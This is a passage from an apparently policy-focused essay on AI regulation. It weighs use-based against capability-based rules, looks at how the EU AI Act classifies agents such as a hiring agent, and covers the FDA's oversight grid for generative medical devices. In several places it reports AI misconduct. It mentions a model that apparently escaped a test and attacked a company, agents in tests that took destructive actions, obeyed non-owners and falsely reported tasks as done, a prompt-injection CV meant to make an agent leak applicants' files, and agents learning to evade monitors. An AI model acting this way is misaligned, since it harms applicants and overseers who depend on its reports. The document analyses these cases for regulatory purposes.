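Both approaches could miss the harm done by a dictation program on a phone, which has little capability by current standards and no decision authority, because the user can correct the text before sending it. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five commercial speech recognition systems on 19.8 hours of interviews from five US cities. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. At those rates, a dictated message of 200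 words would contain about 70 errors for a Black speaker and 38 for a white speaker.

Neither approach would put such a program in a high tier, which seems right for dictation. A law that required a conformity assessment for every tool with uneven error rates would cover a huge number of products, most of which do little damage. But the harm adds up over millions of users, and it grows when the same program is used in an office. The European Commission's draft exemption for systems that transcribe interviews with benefit applicants is harder to defend if officials rely on the transcripts a month later and the transcripts contain twice as many errors for some applicants as for others.

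| Case | Capability | Authority | Role-based rules | Capability rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Almost none | High | Catch it if they cover ordinary software | Miss it |
| OpenAI's test | High | None assigned | Miss it | Cover the developer, but California did not count the incident as reportable |
| Instagram assistant | Fairly high | High | Mostly miss it, because the use is not listed | May cover the model, but do not address this harm |
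| Dictation program | Low | Low | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |

### The argument for regulating use

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) compares predictive and generative systems to argue for regulating what people do with AI. A predictive system has one task, such as estimating whether a tenant will pay the rent. Developers can check its predictions against known outcomes, and regulators can start from familiar concerns about fairness and due process. A generative model can write children's stories, draft contracts or screen job applicants, and each use raises different legal questions. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, which do not correspond to any particular harm. The paper concludes that rules based on these features are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

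Robodebt supports the claim that harm depends on context. Dividing annual income by 26 is harmless in a table of national statistics, but it did enormous damage when a debt collection system used it.

Technical criteria also go out of date and invite evasion. A compute threshold may leave out cheap bots that spread misinformation but include a large climate model. Wang and Barocas compare such thresholds with the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones the rules covered. An AI developer could similarly respond to a compute threshold by reaching the same capability with less training.

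Existing regulators also know their fields. Copyright lawyers and weapons inspectors rely on different precedents and tolerate different amounts of risk, so a single AI policy might serve neither group well. But expertise doesn't always prevent harm. The officials behind Robodebt worked in the welfare system, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that they had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. No one outside the government departments had both the power and the motive to stop them early.

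OpenAI's test is the hardest of the four cases for this side, because there was no use to regulate. Wang and Barocas have an answer, since they accept rules about the technology itself under three conditions:

- Rules that ignore the technology are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology or its configuration.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

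The attack on Hugging Face seems to meet most of this test. Computer crime law applies only after an attack, and may not apply at all if no person intended it. The risk is now clearly plausible, although this attack did little lasting damage. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on the rule, but a duty to report such incidents would place very little burden on a developer. Wang and Barocas name loss of control and biological weapons as catastrophic risks that could justify regulating the technology. They therefore disagree with supporters of frontier laws mostly about how far such rules should extend beyond these risks.

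Another suggestion is to look at the whole chain of steps that leads to a harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a pathogen's genome, materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A government can screen orders for materials or license researchers, and these controls work whichever model the attacker consults. AI could weaken them by finding a route that uses uncontrolled materials or by shortening the early steps. The approach looks less promising for cyberattacks, which have few physical steps, such as ordering materials, for a government to control.

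In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on making every model safe or keeping models away from dangerous people. They call *resilience*, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, the most neglected of these defences. The essay announces a research organisation and doesn't argue that use-based laws are better than capability-based ones. But if this forecast is right, a rule that covers a few developers can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The delay may still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their software.

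### The argument for regulating capability

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, is an early statement of the opposing argument. They identify three problems with highly capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after a model is released, and abilities spread quickly as others copy or steal them. They propose safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments can see what developers are doing, and enforcement of the standards, possibly through licences.

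Misuse is a serious problem for any law that depends on intended purpose. A provider can write "not for use in cyberattacks" in the manual, but an attacker will ignore it. An attacker also doesn't need a bank or benefits office to give the model authority. The model's capabilities and refusals limit the attacker, and the developer has far more control over both than anyone else.

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht extends the argument to harm that occurs without anyone misusing the AI. He argues that product rules don't cover models that a developer runs internally. The attack on Hugging Face fits this well, although OpenAI was testing its models and not yet using them for work. He adds that responsibility becomes hard to assign as agents become more autonomous, because some will act on vague instructions or serve many people at once. He wants rules aimed at what goes into AI, including the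 companies that build it and whoever controls data and computing power, which is broader than a threshold for individual models.

Leicht's other objection to product rules is that they account for harms but not benefits. The same knowledge helps a model tutor children and assist criminals, and a developer can't easily remove one ability without the other. Groups that focus on one harm, such as scams or lost jobs, will overlook the benefits. This is a fair criticism of some proposals, but a rule for the whole model is cruder because it restricts good and bad uses together. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US export controls of June led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within hours for every customer, including anyone using them to teach children.

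Leicht accepts that his approach would let through "some preventable near-future harms", such as scams and lost jobs. Robodebt shows how large a preventable harm from ordinary software can be. He justifies this by arguing that supporters of AI regulation have limited political capital and must choose. California is a counterexample, since in September 2025 it both completed its privacy regulations on automated decisions and enacted SB 53. The regulations hardly competed with SB 53 for legislators' attention because a privacy agency issued them under an older statute.

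Another argument for regulating the developer is that it can repair faults its customers can't. Suppose 5,000 companies build support assistants on one model, and a certain phrasing makes the model ignore its instructions. Each company could add its own filter, but many wouldn't know about the problem, and none could retrain the model. The developer could fix it once for all of them. Wang and Barocas accept part of this argument, noting that the few companies at the top of the supply chain control the core components and have great market power, so they shouldn't escape responsibility. But each company knows whether its assistant can reset passwords or only quote opening hours, and the developer doesn't.

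A more recent defence of frontier laws rests on uncertainty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

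SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that an AI system had broken out of a test and attacked a company. A law of this kind should collect such evidence. Ziosi and the other writers call for California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Several of these writers have since moved to organisations with a stake in these laws, including Anthropic and the state office that receives the reports.

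Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to start with transparency, because detailed rules could turn into "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this approach is too slow given Amodei's own forecast that very powerful AI is only one or two years away. The objection is strong if the forecast is right, since gathering evidence and then legislating could easily take longer than that, but starting with transparency looks sensible if progress takes a decade.

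### Cost, timing and evasion

Rules based on use spread their cost over many organisations. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. The organisation using the system would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These estimates are for an early draft of the Act, but they indicate the scale of the costs, which would be noticeable to a small firm with one product.

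Training a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A frontier developer could easily afford a $1.4 million safety team, which would add only 1% to that cost. Capability rules can therefore require expensive work from a few companies without burdening everyone else. A government also needs fewer inspectors for ten developers than for thousands of benefits offices, clinics and lenders, though the inspectors need rarer skills.

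Use-based duties fall on whoever chose the use, which matters when that choice causes the harm. In Robodebt, the government designed the program, ran it and collected the money, so no supplier could have prevented the harm. In OpenAI's test, by contrast, only the developer could have prevented it.

Capability rules can apply earliest, before a model has any users. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply before a system goes on sale, while the credit and automated-decision laws protect a person mainly after the decision. Protection after the decision is better suited to harms that a court can reverse than to those it can't, such as deaths in an epidemic. The Australian government could refund the money it had wrongly collected, but the Royal Commission also heard evidence linking the debts to suicides.

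Each approach can also be evaded in a different way. Under rules based on decision authority, a provider can describe an evaluation as preparation, or a lender can claim that a score hardly mattered. Someone with the case files can often find out whether such a claim is false. Under rules based on capability, a developer can honestly and legally stay below a compute threshold by training more efficiently, and the model may be just as dangerous as one above the threshold.

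### What incident records can show

Counts of past incidents may not settle which approach catches more. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases and classed 43% as malicious use, which includes fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks.

That figure supports the claim that misusers ignore intended purpose, but it is much weaker support for compute thresholds. Many of these cases involve deepfakes, such as fake advertisements that appear to show a celebrity recommending an investment. Criminals can make those with tools trained using far less than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

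The share of incidents involving malicious use also depends heavily on which incidents one counts. Allmendinger and colleagues limited their main analysis to the 1,901 incidents they could match to the financial filings of a US-listed company. Malicious use made up just 8% of those, mainly because in 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious cases, nobody had identified an organisation that provided or deployed the system.

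Their codebook covers decision authority directly by recording who, if anyone, could review the system's act before it harmed people. It uses the OECD's four levels of autonomy, which range from a tool that a person controls to a system whose acts take effect with no one able to stop them. The person harmed never counts as the reviewer, and an organisation counts only if someone reviewed each case. By this rule, Robodebt's automatic debts would be at the highest level.

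Allmendinger and colleagues do not use the autonomy labels in their results, because they study what companies tell investors about AI risks. Their closest breakdown sorts 1,894 of the matched incidents by where the harm first arose. It arose in the system's own output or behaviour in 58% of them, in the way people used or encountered the system in 25%, and in wider systems such as the labour market in 17%. None of these categories shows whether a person had approved the output. The autonomy labels would need careful checking before anyone relied on them, because language models assigned them from news reports and databases, and even people often disagreed about autonomy in the OECD's survey.

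Press-based records also overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries and omit harms that no journalist hears about. A deepfake of a politician attracts press coverage, but an applicant who is refused a flat because of a score may never learn that the score existed. The databases therefore probably undercount harm from administrative systems that operate out of public view, the kind of harm that use-based rules are best placed to catch.

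Counts also don't measure the size of each harm. Allmendinger and colleagues treat a continuing episode, along with any later lawsuits and investigations, as a single incident. Under that rule, unlawful debts for 433,000 people would count as one incident, the same as one fake video. The study includes only harm that has already occurred, so the catastrophes that frontier laws are meant to prevent have no entries, and we can't tell from their absence whether the laws were working or the danger had never been real.

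## What happens to role-based tiers when one agent detects, recommends and acts?

Each version of the sepsis tool, and each program in the benefits office, had one role in a decision, so a regulator could give it one tier. An agent can fill several roles within a few minutes, finding information about a person, forming a recommendation and carrying it out before anyone has read the information or the recommendation. EU law can still classify such an agent, and often does so sensibly, but the class depends on what the system is for, what it consists of and how it behaves. The provider has to settle these before the sale, but all three can change afterwards in an agent.

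### One hiring agent, step by step

A recruiter has 200 applications for one vacancy. She gives an agent access to the applications, her email and her calendar, and asks it to arrange ten interviews by Friday. The agent extracts each applicant's details into a database, searches for more information, ranks the candidates, emails rejections to 190 and books interviews with the other ten. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes nine common kinds of agent, including one for recruitment that does nearly the same work.

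Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, so each step is high-risk unless it meets one of the four exemption conditions and does not profile anyone. The European Commission's draft guidelines contain a close example for every step except the rejections.

| Step | Closest example in the draft guidelines | Likely class if sold alone |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts details from applications | Software that organises CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
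| Searches for more information | A check of a licence in an official register, or a background check | Exempt for the register, high-risk for the background check |
| Ranks candidates | A matching tool that lists the "top 5 candidates" | High-risk |
| Emails rejections | None, though emails that acknowledge an application are exempt | Depends on who chose the recipients |
| Books interviews | A scheduling tool that compares calendars | Exempt |

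Whether the search step could be exempt depends on the check the agent runs. A register check that returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and refers any problem to staff could be exempt. A background check may combine someone's employment history, online activity and finances into a low, medium or high risk rating, which is profiling and so can't be exempt. An agent told only to find out more about the applicants could run either check.

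The rejection email is the hardest step to classify. The Commission exempts acknowledgement emails because they cannot affect anyone's chances. If the recruiter has chosen whom to reject and the software only sends the letters, sending them is probably also a narrow procedural task. If the agent writes to everyone it ranked below tenth place, sending the email carries out a decision that no person made, even if the letter is identical. The GDPR may then also apply, since its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a solely automated decision.

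Booking interviews is harmless as long as the agent uses only information such as free slots, time zones and a candidate's request for a sign-language interpreter. Nannini and colleagues would treat the step as high-risk if the agent arranged interviews according to applicants' attributes. For example, it might offer slots to applicants in order of rank until none were left.

### The class of the whole agent

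The whole agent is high-risk, and the ranking alone would make it so. The European Commission's rule on linked systems, in paragraph 75 of the draft, matters more for the other steps. It treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and it also applies to agents if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a hiring product into five modules and claiming exemptions for most of them.

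Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. The extraction step would fail this test because the ranking depends on it. If the software overlooks a qualification, the applicant drops in the ranking. A scheduling tool that receives a finished list of invitations from the recruiter would probably pass because it cannot change who is on that list.

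Paragraph 90 doesn't fit well with this. It denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whatever the larger system is for. On a literal reading, the scheduling tool would lose its exemption as soon as any agent used it. The paragraph also cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, not linked systems. This looks like a drafting error, and the Commission probably meant the limits in paragraphs 75 and 76 to apply. The Commission should correct the text before adopting it, because a company that sells calendar software needs to know whether letting agents connect to it will change its legal duties.

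### Harmless steps can add up to a decision

The rule on linked systems matters most when no step looks like an evaluation. Instead of ranking applicants, the recruiter's agent could return incomplete forms, write to the remaining applicants in the order their files arrived and book the first ten who reply. Each task resembles one that the European Commission exempts, but together they eliminate 190 people, some of them only because they were at work when the email came. The Commission regards analysis and filtering of applications as a continuum, so analysis that affects who reaches the next stage counts as filtering. It would very likely treat this agent as high-risk, and it would be right to do so.

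Errors add up in a similar way. If each of five steps handles 98% of applicants correctly, and the errors are independent, the share of applicants affected by at least one error is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$$

An agent that processes 200 applicants in five steps, each 98% accurate, could mishandle about 19 of them. When people pass files from one desk to the next, someone may notice that a degree is missing, but an agent may carry the error through to the rejection. A provider that tests each step separately could therefore report 98% accuracy for all five, even though the product mishandles about one applicant in ten.

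The draft does not specify who should assess the whole system. If one company builds and sells the complete agent, that company is the provider. But an employer might combine a CV reader from one vendor, a calendar tool from another and a general-purpose agent from a third. Each vendor can assess its own product, but only the employer knows how the products fit together. The employer may have become a provider by assembling a high-risk system, perhaps without realising it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities are divided along the supply chain, which could settle the question.

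*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is difficult to divide duties between companies. A model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and customers may never hear about those weaknesses. Some risks arise only when components interact, even though each company made reasonable choices. Placing every duty on one company would therefore make it responsible for things it can neither know nor control.

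The effects of these decisions can also accumulate across employers. Reed and colleagues warn that financial firms whose agents rely on similar models and data may converge on the same strategy without agreeing to. If the same happened in hiring, an applicant whom one agent ranked low might be ranked low everywhere she applied. Each employer would see one ordinary rejection, and assessing one employer's system would not reveal the pattern.

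### The agent may choose its role as it works

Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses and can change as it learns more. The recruiter set a goal of ten interviews and did not ask for a ranking. The agent might apply the recruiter's criteria one week and invent its own the next. Its role in the decision would then change even though nobody had changed the product.

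In one of the European Commission's examples, software that drafts a job description is exempt if a recruiter has already defined the tasks and necessary qualifications. If the software generates the qualifications itself from a brief outline of the post, the Commission considers it high-risk, because the qualifications influence who can succeed. An agent told to "advertise for an accountant" might ask the recruiter which qualifications she wants, or it might fill them in itself. The provider has to choose a class without knowing which the agent will do.

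The AI Act is easier to apply to such agents than most of the laws in earlier sections. Its list covers both recommendations and decisions, so a provider that sells an agent for recruitment can't avoid the high-risk class by pointing out that the agent sometimes only advises. Laws that draw finer distinctions between roles are harder to apply. The depression program's class under EU device law depended on whether a specialist chose the treatment, so an agent that could either choose the treatment or leave the choice to a specialist would presumably need the higher class, even if the specialist nearly always chose. California's test of human involvement applies to particular decisions, so an employer could be covered for some rejections but not others, and would need records showing which applicants a person had really considered.

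An agent may also choose its own components. According to Reed and colleagues, it can use other AI systems, including untrustworthy ones, as assistants. Paragraph 75 requires a provider to assess linked systems together, but the provider can't assess a link that the agent makes six months after the sale. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. That seems feasible for an agent with a fixed set of tools, but the inventory could never be complete for one that can browse the whole web and use other agents.

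### A general tool has no narrow purpose

The hiring agent has a purpose that its provider can name, but a general assistant may manage email, calendars, travel and documents for millions of people. Suppose one user asks it to adapt her CV to a vacancy. This is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses because the candidate, not the employer, controls the tool. If the employer then asks the same assistant to choose between her CV and 40 others, that is a high-risk use. Nannini and colleagues observe that the same architecture can carry almost no duties under the Act in one setting and the full set in another.

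The European Commission deals with this in paragraph 12 of its general principles, under which a broadly marketed system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's "functionalities and capabilities". Capability therefore affects a tier that is supposed to depend on purpose. The provider of an assistant that can read and compare 41 CVs has to consider recruitment, whereas a simple chatbot that can't open attachments leaves its provider little to exclude.

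Without paragraph 12, a specialised recruitment tool would be high-risk, while an equally capable assistant might not be, because its maker advertised it for general use without naming any specific purpose.

A provider can either accept high-risk status, which would mean preparing the assistant for uses as different as marking exams, assessing credit and examining asylum claims, or exclude the listed uses clearly in all its materials. Most providers will surely prefer the exclusions. Paragraph 12 requires them to describe the limits coherently but does not require them to block the uses. Nannini and colleagues recommend technical restrictions as well as contractual ones. The technical restrictions would help, though a request such as "which of these people should I meet first?" could be about job applicants or customers.

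When a provider consistently excludes a use, the problem is left with the user. A bakery owner might ask her email assistant to pick the three best of 40 applicants. That changes the assistant's intended purpose, so she may take on a provider's duties, including a conformity assessment of a model she can't inspect. She is unlikely to know this, and an authority is unlikely to discover what she did. The assistant's maker could have foreseen the use, but the Commission treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose by definition. If the exclusions were clear enough, the applicants' protection would depend on the bakery complying with rules written for software companies.

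### Users grant the authority

Much of an agent's authority comes from the accounts its user connects and the actions the user lets it take without asking. The recruiter might start by having the agent save rejections as drafts, then a month later allow it to send them. This doesn't change the agent's class under the AI Act, because the hiring agent was already high-risk when she approved every email. With the same permission, a general assistant outside the high-risk class may go from writing drafts to acting on other people, yet its provider has no new class to consider.

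Nannini and colleagues argue that limits on such authority belong outside the model. An agent that summarises email needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. An instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The program that connects the agent to the inbox should give it no way to delete email. An agent also shouldn't have more access than the person asking it to act, which is hard to ensure when one agent holds the credentials for a company's customer records, email, cloud servers and payments.

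Limits of this kind don't prevent an agent from doing harm with permissions it legitimately has. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a job applicant could hide text in a CV telling the agent to email her the other candidates' files. An agent that is allowed to read applications and send email already has the permissions it needs to do this. A survey by Kim and colleagues, cited by Nannini and colleagues, found that current defences reduce individual kinds of failure but don't prevent an agent from misusing actions it is permitted to take.

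Tests of deployed agents suggest that this is a practical problem. Nannini and colleagues also describe how Shapira and colleagues attacked agents that had email, lasting memory and the ability to run commands directly on a computer. The agents carried out destructive actions and obeyed people who were not their owners. Some reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. A recruiter who relied on an agent's report that it had contacted every candidate might not know that some had been missed.

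### How people supervise agents

The most detailed figures on supervision come from software development. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work that the agent does in response to one message.)

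These users seem to have stopped approving each step and instead monitor the agent more loosely, stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a sensible use of their time, but it differs from the safeguard that most laws on human review describe, because the agent may already have acted by the time the person intervenes.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Like the Polish clerks' override rate, this figure alone can't show that the users were careless. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to find that frequent prompts are of little use, because it was introducing a feature that replaces many of them with automatic checks.

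Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible. These judgements are rough because another AI model made them from limited information.

Irreversible actions can be a small share of what an agent does and still include nearly everything that matters. If the hiring agent takes 20 actions for each of 200 applicants, such as opening a file or copying a date, it takes 4,000 in all, and the 190 rejections are less than 5% of them. A recruiter who spent five seconds approving each action would need more than five and a half hours, and she might well be clicking without reading by the time a rejection appeared. The record would then show that a human had approved every action, even though she had exercised very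 little judgement.

Hiring may also be harder to supervise than coding. A programmer can run the code, see it fail and restore the previous version. The recruiter never meets the candidates the agent wrongly rejected, so she gets little feedback on whether she was right to trust it.

Developers of consumer assistants have often added safeguards for email and purchases. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it trained the agent to ask for permission before making a purchase and required users to watch while it sent email. OpenAI chose these safeguards itself. The AI Act does not require an assistant outside the high-risk class to stop at the same points, and a company can remove them in an update. Outsiders may also struggle to learn what safeguards exist. According to Nannini and colleagues, the 2025 AI Agent Index covered 30 deployed products and found that fewer than 20% of developers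 disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations.

An agent may learn to avoid being checked, even by an attentive user. Both legal studies warn that *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, may reward an agent for evading its monitors if that helps it reach the goal. Telling the agent to accept oversight would then not be enough, for the same reason that telling it not to delete files is not enough.

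### Behaviour can change after the assessment

A hiring agent that passes its assessment in January may treat applicants differently by June. Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* is a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues apply the definition to three kinds of change:

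- *Foreseen adaptation* does not count. If the provider tested and documented how the agent chooses from a listed set of tools, the agent can keep choosing among them.
- *Learning after release* may count if it alters the model's internal parameters or the way it separates acceptable from unacceptable candidates, and the assessment did not cover this.
- *Emergent drift* is the hardest to classify. The agent may find new ways to combine its tools, or build up a memory that gradually changes how it works.

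Memory could cause the hiring agent's behavior to drift without any change to the model. Each time the recruiter removes someone from the shortlist, the agent might save a note about her preferences. If she happened to remove several people with career breaks, the notes could lead the agent to rank such people lower for every later vacancy, even if no single note looked discriminatory.

Product law's test for changed software depends on the change happening at a particular time. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, an update makes software a new product if it alters the functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard or risk has worsened, and someone then supplies the modified product. An agent that accumulates notes has no update to examine and no new date of supply. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest structural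 tension in the current framework.

One paper concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements. A provider that can't tell when an agent has moved outside the behaviour it assessed can't show that the agent is still accurate and robust, or that people can still oversee it. The provider would at least need to save regular versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, and decide how much deviation triggers an investigation.

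The argument is convincing, but it doesn't rule out every agent that changes. A provider could clear the hiring agent's memory after each vacancy and fix its list of tools, which would make the agent less convenient but much easier to trace. Nannini and colleagues also cite a study by Rath that measured several kinds of drift in groups of agents, so at least some drift is detectable. But Rath found that behaviour did not deteriorate at a steady rate, which means an occasional check could miss a sudden change.

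Small changes are also hard to detect because the provider needs data on many applicants. If the agent used to shortlist 30% of applicants with career breaks and now shortlists 25%, the provider would need about 1,250 such applicants from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. One employer might take years to collect that many. A provider could combine data from all its customers, but if each customer's agent had built up a different memory, the combined figure could hide the largest changes in individual agents.

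Nannini and colleagues presented their conclusion in April 2026 as the current legal position, but legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules. An agent already on the market when those rules start will be exempt until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether accumulated memory can change a system's *design*. If it can't, an agent's behavior could drift for years without the agent losing its exemption.

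### Are the existing definitions enough?

The European Commission does not see a need for a separate legal category for AI agents. It states on its AI Act help page that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", but calls its views on agents preliminary. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and has an interface, so both the model rules and the system rules can apply to it.

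The Commission is right about the definitions, and Nannini and colleagues agree that an agent meets every part of the definition of an AI system. Adding a definition of "agent" would probably mostly start arguments about which products it covers. The disagreement is about whether the duties work once the law applies. A law can cover the hiring agent completely and still require an assessment that goes out of date when the agent saves its next note.

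Reed and colleagues trace the difficulty to three assumptions in the regulatory systems they studied, which include UK financial regulation and data protection law as well as the AI Act:

- The regulated organisation can identify and control the risks of its own activities and of the technology it buys.
- People make the decisions and carry them out, so a court or regulator can judge them by what a competent person would have done.
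- The organisation can explain its decisions and its failures.

An employer with a hiring agent may not fit any of these. The employer doesn't know the model's weaknesses, no person made the decision, and the agent's explanation of a rejection may be plausible without being true. Reed and colleagues also find the AI Act both too broad and too narrow, because it sets detailed procedures that may not suit a particular use and misses risks that nobody anticipated in 2024. Their criticism of the procedures seems more serious for agents, since a regulator can confirm that a provider tested its agent and wrote the required documents without learning how the agent behaves today.

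They propose supervising agents during operation, with live access to logs and the power to suspend a system, and bringing suppliers within the rules. They expect that other AI systems would have to do much of the monitoring. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, so their preference for partnership between regulators and companies calls for some caution, although their call to regulate suppliers would hardly favour Microsoft.

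Autonomy creates fewer problems for laws that require a result. When the Dutch tax authority faced a finding that its scoring system had discriminated against benefit applicants, it argued that no human had decided to discriminate. According to Reed and colleagues, the data protection authority rejected this, because an organisation that deploys a system and uses its output is responsible for it. An employer that blamed its hiring agent could expect the same answer. But this responsibility usually takes effect after the harm, and only if someone can show what happened.

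The AI Act gives job applicants little help with that until the high-risk rules start. Its transparency rules have applied since August 2026, so an applicant who chats with the agent should learn that it is AI, but the provider does not yet have to keep records of how the agent ranked her. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring can count against a company, since it produces evidence of failures that the company could otherwise claim it didn't know about. The Act's logging duties will reduce the incentive to avoid monitoring for recruitment agents from December 2027. They will not apply to the bakery's email assistant if its maker has successfully excluded recruitment and the owner doesn't know that she has become a provider.

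## How could oversight be graded for systems that act?

The IMDRF's grid for medical software has no separate cell for a product that carries out its own advice. The US FDA sketches a grid with such a cell in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The paper also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to act on these ideas.

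### Activity and consequences

The FDA would grade each function of a device on two axes. The activity axis has four positions, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) sets out:

- *Non-directive information*, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- *Action-directing information*, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
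- *Supervised action*, in which the software prescribes a drug, assigns a diagnosis or starts a set of orders while a health professional supervises.
- *Fully autonomous action*, in which it does so without supervision.

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces examples in which suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising on how to adjust long-acting insulin is high-risk even though the system only provides information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

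The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" does not undo that. A chatbot may also move from general information to instructions, so the agency would consider realistic conversations as a whole. This would make it harder for a company to lower its product's grade by rewording the label, as the maker of the sepsis tool could.

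Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to ISO 14971, a standard for managing device risks that combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is useful, but the probability has two parts that are worth separating:

$$R = e \times u \times s$$

Here $e$ is the chance that an output is wrong, $u$ is the chance that nobody corrects it in time, and $s$ is the severity of the resulting harm. More autonomy raises $u$, and the consequences axis measures $s$. Neither axis measures $e$, so two agents with the same authority and the same stakes would share a place on the grid even if one made ten times as many mistakes.

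### Testing the finished device

The FDA's response to that gap is a competence test modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. It would start with benchmarking, a set of tests outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the maker would use those that fit the device's purpose and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended purpose when a user tries to manipulate the device, and calculating doses for patients with poor kidney function. One element, specific to agents, covers planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for a person before an irreversible action.

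The maker would then confirm the results in clinical conditions. It might run the device on old patient records or in *shadow deployment*, where the software works on live cases but its output doesn't affect anyone's care. Only some devices would need a prospective trial.

This brings capability back into a scheme based on authority and stakes, but the FDA would assess it by testing the finished device as configured for use, rather than by applying a compute threshold or testing the underlying model alone. An agent with a modest model and reliable tools might therefore pass when one with the best model available fails because of a faulty connection to the hospital's ordering system.

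The agency has asked separately how an agent's autonomy, tools, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the standard it must meet. Some agents, such as those that coordinate appointments or write clinical notes, would fall outside device law, while an agent that controls another device or takes clinically significant action could fall within it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents, does not specify how much testing each part of the grid would require, and does not connect the grid to the existing device classes.

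The most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, strongly supports this because a study before release examines one version of a product that will change. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its argument is sound within limits. Monitoring works well when mistakes are small, visible and frequent enough to count, but it is a poor substitute for earlier testing when the first serious mistake could kill someone. Lenz adds that FDA guidance has allowed this kind of exchange before, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice.

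Companies may wait a long time for firm rules. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

### What the commenters want

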